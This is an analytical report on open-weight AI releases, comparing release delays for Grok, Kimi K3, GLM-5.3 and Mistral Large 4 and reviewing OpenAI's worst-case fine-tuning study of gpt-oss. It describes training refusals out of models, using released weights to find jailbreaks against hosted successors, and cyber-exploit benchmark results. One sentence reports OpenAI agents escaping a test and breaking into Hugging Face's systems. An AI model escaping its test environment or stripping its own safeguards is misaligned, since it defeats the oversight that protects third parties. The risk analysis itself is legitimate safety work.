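In his August 2025 announcement, Musk wrote that xAI would make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months", or around February 2026. On 9 February 2026, LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that he had answered "Yes", without giving a date, when someone on X asked whether the company would still do it. There seems to be no report of xAI releasing the weights in February or later.

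xAI did open something else on 15 July 2026. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) describes the release of the source code for Grok Build, a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer and relies on the Grok 4.5 model. The published code covers the assistant's main loop, its tools, its interface and its system of extensions. None of these is a set of model weights. Infobae writes that users can now run the assistant without xAI's usage limits, but for that they would need a model on their own hardware, and Grok 4.5 was not part of the release. Researchers had found that earlier versions of the assistant uploaded whole code repositories without clear consent, and publishing the code let users check that it no longer did so.

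Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists Grok 3 as available only through an API. This is weak evidence that the weights were still private, because the table lists Grok-2 the same way, even though xAI had published Grok-2's weights nine months earlier.

### Release delay against catch-up time

The table compares how long xAI took to open its models with how long rival open-weight models took to catch up. The scores come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch's index, so they differ slightly from the October 2025 scores for the same models.

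| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted launch | November 2023 | 13 August 2024 | 17 February 2025 |
| Weights | 17 March 2024 (base model only) | By 24 August 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 |
| Release delay | About 4½ months | About 12 months | About 12 months if xAI had kept to the date |
| Index score | None | 130.8 (December 2024 version) | 139.2 |
| First open-weight model to score higher | Unknown | Phi-4, 12 December 2024 (131.2) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (139.9) |
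| Catch-up time | Unknown | About 4 months | None, as R1 came out first |
| Best open-weight score when the weights appeared or were due | 117.7 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 145.8 (Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version) | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) |

Other developers' open-weight models had caught up with Grok 2 about eight months before xAI published its weights. Phi-4 passed it 4 months after its hosted launch, but only by a third of a point, which is well within the noise. Counting from DeepSeek-V3 instead, which scored 133.1 two weeks later, lengthens the catch-up time only to 4½ months. If a difference of less than two points counts as a tie, Grok 2 never led open-weight models, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.1 and came out three weeks before Grok 2's hosted launch.

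By 24 August 2025, at least 14 open-weight models or versions had higher scores than Grok 2. The best of them was 15 points ahead, almost twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March, scored 131.1 with a tenth as many weights, so a person with one good graphics processor could already run a model about as capable as Grok 2, which needed eight. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* also reported that Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 were now leading the field.

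An open-weight model with an equal score came out four weeks before Grok 3 launched. Grok 3's score is for the version that xAI offered to programmers in April 2025, and the app's separate reasoning mode might have done better. Even with a considerably higher score, Grok 3 would have lost its lead long before February 2026, the date promised for opening it. With its actual score, it would have been nine points behind Kimi K2.5 on that date.

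Grok-1 is the unclear case because Epoch's table has no score for it. The best score for any open-weight model when it was opened was Mixtral 8x7B's 117.7, so Grok-1 may have been the strongest downloadable model. Llama 3 70B reached 122.7 a month later, on 18 April 2024, so any lead Grok-1 had was short unless it scored higher than that. GPT-4's original version scored 126.

### What a late release adds to the risk

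xAI's release of Grok 2 did not raise the highest general ability available in open-weight models, because the model was 15 points below what others had already released. Any number of similar releases would also leave that maximum unchanged. This is a stronger argument for publication than the small increase that OpenAI cited for GPT-2.

An old model can improve after its weights are released, though. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, and further training raised the score from 133.1 to 139.9. An equal gain would take Grok 2 to about 138, still eight points below the best open-weight model in August 2025. But if a model trailed by only three or four points, similar training could close the gap, so its score at release would be a poor guide to what skilled users could make of it.

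A general index can also miss unusual skill at a particular dangerous task. The European Open Source AI Index found that Grok 2's model card contains only instructions for use, so outsiders cannot tell from the card whether xAI tested the model for such skills or tried fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

Releasing an old model's weights could also put its hosted successors at risk. Someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the old model's refusals, then try them on the newer model. This might work better the more similar the two models are in design and training. Stronger open-weight models from other companies are less useful for this, so the index comparison does not cover this risk.

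Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* mentions a more visible worry, that earlier versions of Grok gave hateful and conspiratorial answers. Those answers did damage on a platform with millions of readers, but the same tendency adds less to the risk from downloadable weights, because anyone who wants such text can fine-tune a better model to write it.

The availability of stronger open models also reduced the benefits of releasing Grok 2. A company choosing a model in August 2025 had little reason to take Grok 2, which had a restrictive licence and needed eight processors, over a stronger model with a freer licence. Grok 2 is mainly useful to researchers who want to study a chatbot that many people used.

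### ERNIE 4.5 and AlphaFold 3

The Chinese company Baidu opened a model much sooner. It launched ERNIE 4.5 as a hosted model on 16 March 2025 and published weights under the Apache 2.0 licence 106 days later, on 30 June, a date it had announced in February. The release was a family of ten models of different sizes, so the largest may not be identical to the one Baidu had been hosting. The delay of three and a half months is shorter than most of the lags measured for open-weight models. A developer that opens its model this quickly can make an ability publicly available before its rivals do. This is even more likely for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which their developers opened days after first hosting them.

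Google DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3 only partly. The model, which it developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules they bind to, including DNA and possible drugs. The developers described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 and offered a hosted service for non-commercial use, but they published no code. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work. On 11 November, about six months later, Google DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them.

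The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a similar model with downloadable weights, on 9 September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3. In the company's own tests, Chai-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. Researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely. If Chai-1's results hold up, the catch-up time was about four months. The release delay has no end date, because the public still cannot download AlphaFold 3's weights without approval. Google DeepMind can decide who gets its model by screening applicants, but these alternatives leave it with much less influence over who can predict protein structures at this level.

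### Former flagships that remain closed

Anthropic and Google have never published the weights of a Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI has not opened a former flagship since GPT-2. Its gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma models are separate products built to be released with open weights.

In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 only as a hosted service. Selling access would pay for research, most people could not run such a large model, and hosting made it easier to respond to misuse. The first two reasons weaken once a model is retired, because it no longer earns money and models of GPT-3's size have become common among open-weight releases. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. Anthropic treats protecting its weights from theft as part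 of its safety policy. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give outsiders access to them.

General ability is a weak reason to keep the oldest of these models closed. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemma 3 27B scores higher than the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (127.8). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, well above the original GPT-4 and also above GPT-4.5 (137.7). Both companies have thus released open models that are stronger, on average, than some flagships they keep closed. They may keep those flagships closed because the weights could reveal design choices that are still in use, reproduce private or copyrighted text from the training data, or help attackers find weaknesses in current models.

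Researchers who want retired models opened point out that nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after its provider withdraws it. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that scientists had used in about a hundred papers. It later restored access for researchers, but only at its own discretion. The other main argument for opening retired models comes from users who have grown attached to a model or built their work around it. Some of those who campaigned against the retirement of GPT-4o asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights.

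Supervised access would meet most of the researchers' needs without an irreversible release, if the company keeps the old model running and does not accept only friendly applicants. It would do little for GPT-4o's users, who want to talk to the model every day. Only releasing the weights would guarantee them access that a company could not later withdraw, although few own the hardware to run such a model.

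## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, hosted first and opened days later

xAI took about a year to open Grok 2, and by then better open-weight models were easy to find. In 2026 several developers moved much faster. They launched a new flagship as a hosted service, set a date for publishing its weights, and met it within days or weeks, while the model was still among the strongest that anyone could download. During that short period, outsiders can test the model and its developer can still change or cancel the release. Testing helps only if it uncovers the important problems in time and the developer is willing to act on them.

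### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of its cyber skills on 23 July. They found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber in June, but far below the best closed models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
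| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | About 76% on average |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of ten | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage from 24 July. Kimi K3 earned its 32% entirely from partial credit and never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. It leads GLM-5.2 by eight points, more than the three-point difference between GLM-5.2's score in this assessment and its score in the one CAISI published two weeks earlier.

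The samples are too small to give precise success rates. If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of achieving full code execution on each flaw, it would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 41. One complete run in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so the single complete run matters more for risk than the average of 17 steps. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

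UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August without explaining what they had changed. The weights had been public for 16 days by then, so only the original findings could have influenced the release. The main findings were already in the July version. The Decoder reported the zero-in-41 result and the warning about weakly defended networks that month, and TechInformed described the complete run before the update. The step averages may be original or revised.

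Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The release delay was 11 days, as planned.

### What testers could not do through hosted access

The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, citing the specifics of its hosting setup without saying what the obstacle was. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores of the other models, which each completed more tasks.

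In its July study of the cyber lag, AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Its fullest test would therefore come too late to affect the release.

With only hosted access, the testers also could not edit Kimi K3's weights to remove refusals, or fine-tune it on hacking tasks and measure the improvement. CAISI stated in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that its safeguard tests covered only attempts to trick the model through prompts. Being unable to remove refusals mattered little for Kimi K3, which attempted exploits and attacks anyway. The lack of fine-tuning mattered more, because tests of the hosted model could not show how far further training might raise the 32% score.

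Testers must also trust that the developer will publish the same model it hosts. Moonshot could have changed Kimi K3 between 23 and 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware can check for such a change by repeating the tests on the downloaded weights.

Some organisations cannot take part in hosted testing. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the Italian technology company noze, points out that a firm whose code must stay on its own machines cannot use a model available only through an API. Such a firm has to wait for the weights, which attackers get on the same day.

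### GLM-5.3 and its two weeks of safety work

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's cyber skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

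Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the start. According to eWeek, Z.ai reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing.

Reports give different dates for the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A later post, noze's *GLM-5.3*, says they were published on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. noze consulted the download page on 2 September, and the earlier date may come from files that Z.ai uploaded before opening them to the public. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from 29 August, says Z.ai announced the release the night before. This report is closer to the event and follows the company's own announcement, so 28 August is the better date, which makes the release delay 14 days.

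*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the full model's were still due. Flash has about 320 billion weights and the full model has 753 billion. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Flash combined the two into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

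Z.ai has given little detail about what it did during the two weeks. It said publicly that it had carried out a comprehensive safety evaluation, but its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), contains no results from one. The cyber scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so either the safety work did not change the model's cyber skills or Z.ai did not measure them again.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is almost the same, but it requires a security review by Z.ai if a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue wants to offer the model as a hosted service. The clause gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies but, like Grok 2's terms, none over criminals. GLM-5.3-Flash's licence does not include it.

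### Z.ai's cyber scores

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours (of 869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours (of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

These scores are from Z.ai's model card. eWeek attributes the Claude scores to Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5. GLM-5.3 is narrowly ahead on CyberGym and far behind the two closed models at building exploits.

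CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much information they give the model about the bug it has to trigger. According to noze, the same model in the benchmark's original paper succeeded 3% of the time at the lowest level and 17% at the highest. Z.ai's model card does not give the level, and on 18 August GLM-5.3 was not on the public leaderboard kept by the benchmark's maintainers, so a lead of less than one point is weak evidence of a real difference.

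The ExploitBench comparison probably mixes results from different setups. Z.ai's notes describe how it ran GLM-5.3 but not the other models, and its 32.2% for Kimi K3 is the figure ThreatCluster had reported from the government assessment in July.

Z.ai adjusted the two-hour limit on ExploitGym for each model's usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so it is not two hours of clock time. noze takes this to mean that both models got the same number of tokens. The card's wording fits at least as well with a limit that let faster models write more. In that case, GLM-5.3 would have had up to about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 only 290,000. But Kimi K3 would have had about 860,000 tokens in the six-hour test, where it solved 70 tasks, compared with GLM-5.3's 105 in two hours. Speed could therefore explain part of GLM-5.3's lead but not all of it.

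Independent results came only after the release. On 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared, CAISI published an assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests on 29 September. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, or 12%. Kimi K3 had failed on all 41 flaws in July, which would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if it were as able as GLM-5.3. The test setups may have differed, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

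Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous, but its ExploitBench result is consistent with Z.ai's claim of a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

### One base model, two very different results

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and GLM-5.3 was ready 59 days later. In that time the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours more than tripled.

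Z.ai used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This needs a large supply of tasks with reliable scores, more than Z.ai's staff could write. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had AI agents build many of the workspaces. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

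The new cyber skills were only partly "emergent", as Z.ai calls them. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but according to DeepLearning.AI, the gains in building exploits went beyond what Z.ai was aiming for. Training a model to find flaws for defenders may therefore also make it much better at exploiting them.

This makes forecasts from a single test less reliable. AISI measured GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed frontier on short cyber tasks, but that result applied to the model as Z.ai released it. Two months later, the same base supported a far stronger model. A forecaster who watched only for new base models, which require long and costly training runs, would have missed the improvement.

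GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle another company or a government could have done similar training on them, though few criminal groups could have. Z.ai has not published the training data behind the gains, and outsiders would have needed to build their own tasks and rent a large amount of computing power. Other developers might also gain less from the same method if their base models were weaker or they had already done more post-training.

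Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, almost four times as many as GLM-5.3, and they have been public since July. Skilled users could improve the model by post-training, so its 32% on ExploitBench is a lower limit on what it could score in their hands. How much higher it could score is unknown, and GLM-5.3's 30-point gain does not show that Kimi K3 would gain as much. A gain of that size also does not shorten the lag by a fixed number of months, since closed developers can improve their own models by post-training too.

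### Brockman's warning and the case for release

On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He argued that attackers would gain skills that closed developers keep behind filters and account checks. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and a few weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, but neither fact refutes his argument.

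Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and it could cite Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. Z.ai acknowledged that releasing the weights would end its control over how people modified and used GLM-5.3.

The company's best evidence for the shield was a public register of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects. According to noze, outside partners had submitted most of the entries, with one security company responsible for 56%, so the total doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can find by itself. On 18 August, 2,383 of the flaws were still under embargo, meaning Z.ai had not published the details. Embargoes normally give maintainers time to write a fix, but two weeks was a short time for volunteers to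 fix hundreds of serious flaws before attackers could run the same model.

DeepLearning.AI's article welcomed the release because everyone can study, modify and run the model. It also suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws. That was a reasonable inference about Kimi K3, but within about a month the result was no longer a good guide to the next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which produced 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's later testing.

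By the end of October, Lambert was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He described "Black October", a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The wave alone cannot settle the argument about open weights, because defenders disclose flaws too, and both attackers and defenders could have used closed models.

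### Mistral Large 4, and whether testing changed a release

The French company Mistral followed the same pattern. It offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* confirms that they appeared on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights. By Mistral's account, it scores higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index than any other Western open-weight model, but lower than several Chinese ones. Companies need a commercial licence to host it for others.

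Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company has measured for an open model. The model does not refuse the other 3.4%, even before anyone has altered the weights. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. It also says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models, but this does not establish that ENISA examined Mistral Large 4 before 29 October.

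| Model | Hosted | Weights published | Release delay | First published government test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | 23 July, before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | 17 September, after the weights |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 days | None reported |

There is no sign that an outside test changed any of these releases. Moonshot kept to its planned date after UK AISI and CAISI published their findings. It had little reason to stop, since the findings placed Kimi K3 well below models customers could already use. How Moonshot would have responded to a more worrying result is unknown.

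Z.ai's own testing affected its timing, because the company announced the two-week delay after seeing GLM-5.3's cyber scores. The effect was small, since Moonshot had waited only three days less, 11 days in all, without publicly citing safety. Z.ai also set the length of the delay in advance and kept to it, and it didn't publish what result would have made it postpone the release further. OpenAI hadn't specified this for GPT-2 either, but it had almost nine months to change its mind.

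## gpt-oss and the test of a model as attackers could modify it

The government testers who examined Kimi K3 through hosted access could not fine-tune it, but a developer can fine-tune its own model before releasing the weights. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, it trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and results, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used them.

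OpenAI built gpt-oss as an open-weight model and did not first offer it as a closed one. The larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI fine-tuned only this version for the study.

Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. As Wallace and colleagues point out, refusal rates describe the model as released, which an attacker can modify. OpenAI therefore asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level in the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model at this level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To judge whether gpt-oss could reach that level, OpenAI compared it with its closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. OpenAI also compared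 it with rival open-weight models to see whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what such models could already do in biology.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed the attackers would be a group with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such a group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI played the attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers' methods.

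The assumed attacker's seven-figure computing budget is large for modifying a model. OpenAI reports that the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker therefore differs from a developer more in expertise and data than in computing power.

The study used two kinds of training. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. Domain training then aimed to make it better at biology or hacking. OpenAI left out a third danger that it tracks, AI speeding up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the High level and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

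### Biology

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and answer specialist questions. The table shows the fine-tuned model's results on the paper's four main tests.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with rival open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Worse | Within noise of all three |
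| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a high-scoring individual | Between the two | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Significantly better |

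The other open-weight models were Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, so refusals did not lower its scores. The model card puts o3 slightly ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. The paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference, but a one-point gap is too small to matter in either direction.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. In its wider assessment, which included longer tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

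OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. It expected o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, to be better at biology because it had not made the same reduction for that model. After anti-refusal training, the two performed about equally well, so reducing the data had done little to limit gpt-oss's skills. But the result also suggests that an attacker would gain little from a quick attempt to put biology data back.

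### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained another copy on 264 hacking challenges, giving it a command line, security tools and a web browser. The company kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. This rule is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 72% of the time.

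The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on the professional challenges. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model solved any of the five simulated networks without help, although OpenAI rated four of them easy. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none even with hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, so a small chance of success could have gone unnoticed. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would fail all 30 trials about 4% of the time.

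Anti-refusal training could not help with the hacking tasks because gpt-oss never refused them. The browser added little, since the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running slow commands until time ran out or dropping a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

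An attacker can also try more than once. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

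The second finding resembles OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2 and has the same weakness, which is that many small increases in risk can add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider total risk as well as the increase. For gpt-oss, the comparison with o3 was meant to cover total risk.

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the results contributed to the release decision. The peer-reviewed version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), instead concludes in its abstract that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

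### Four degrees of as-if-open testing

The table sorts as-if-open tests into four degrees by how much of an attacker's work the testers do themselves, from least to most.

| Degree | What the testers change | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | They test without the provider's filters and account checks, but the model keeps its trained refusals | Abilities that the model refuses to use, and any gains from further training |
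| Refusals trained away | They also train the model to answer dangerous requests | Skills that specialist training could add |
| Domain training | They also fine-tune the model on biology or hacking tasks | Gains from better tools, more data or more computing power |
| Full-effort training | They do the domain training with strong tools and a large computing budget | Methods they did not try or that nobody has invented yet |

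The effect of each degree of modification depends on the domain. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon's long biology questions because it refused to answer, so a test with only the safeguards off would have shown none of its biology knowledge. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and improved the model's biology skills, it scored above the expert baseline. On hacking tasks, training away refusals changed little because the model wasn't refusing, and domain training didn't add much either.

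The gpt-oss study comes closest to full-effort training, because OpenAI used its best methods and assumed a large budget. But the model had only a basic browser or command line, with no software to keep track of a long attack and divide the work among several agents. Other researchers have found such software helpful.

OpenAI tested the other models less aggressively than gpt-oss. It used special prompts to get past the open-weight rivals' refusals but did not fine-tune them. The rivals came close to gpt-oss despite this disadvantage, which supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little. The comparison with o3 also favoured gpt-oss, which makes gpt-oss's lower scores more convincing. But OpenAI did not measure what o3 could do after the same domain training, so the study can't show how dangerous an open-weight model as capable as o3 would be once attackers had fine-tuned it.

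### Whether OpenAI reached the worst case

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the worst case. Their datasets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real flaws still unknown to the software's makers. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but some harmful abilities depend on knowledge that a model might gain only from more training on text.

OpenAI sought outside comments on the method from SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR. METR (2025) notes that OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also did not ask METR to assess what a richer group might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could build on without paying for any of that training. Leaving out such cases is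 a serious omission because the weights will remain available for years.

OpenAI's best answer is that it tried several methods and none helped much with hacking. It had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to change much. This argument is persuasive for small variations on what OpenAI did, but less so for a much larger effort. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. Z.ai's model has more than six times as many weights as gpt-oss and may have had more room to improve. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a model has reached its limit because one round of training did little.

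### A developer judging its own model

OpenAI designed the attack, ran most of the tests and decided what counted as High. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions were not available online.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judges that OpenAI implemented five of the six and only partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they can't check how far either model was from those thresholds.

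Whether a model counts as "expert" on the Tacit Knowledge test depends on the baseline. Every model beat the individual expert score of 63%, but none beat the 80% from the experts' most common answers. By METR's count, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it was an imperfect measure of real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a safety signal the other tests did not. A judgement about biological weapons thus relied heavily on ProtocolQA's 108 questions about laboratory procedures, though o3 and gpt-oss later also fell below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench.

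METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. METR did so and says its conclusions did not change. It reviewed only the method and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### How quickly the baseline dated

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the study. SecureBio had already finished its tests, so it could compare the fine-tuned gpt-oss only with DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model generally did better. In its own follow-up, OpenAI found the two newer models competitive with gpt-oss in biology.

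These releases made gpt-oss easier to justify without making it less capable. If developers consider only the risk a model adds to what is already available, each new open-weight model makes the next one look safer. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly guarded against this, but by February 2026, six months after the gpt-oss release, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored about a point higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index. That index does not measure dangerous biology skills, but o3 was no longer clearly more capable than the models anyone could download.

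The change in cyber ability is easier to see. No model in OpenAI's study completed even an easy simulated network without help. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, in one of ten runs. The networks were different, so the results do not show how fast models improved. Still, a developer that used the 2025 scores as its baseline in 2026 would badly underestimate what open-weight models could do.

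### Tests by other developers

No developer appears to have published a comparable test of an open-weight model it released in 2026. Mistral reported how often Mistral Large 4 refuses malicious cyber requests, which is the kind of measure OpenAI had found insufficient.

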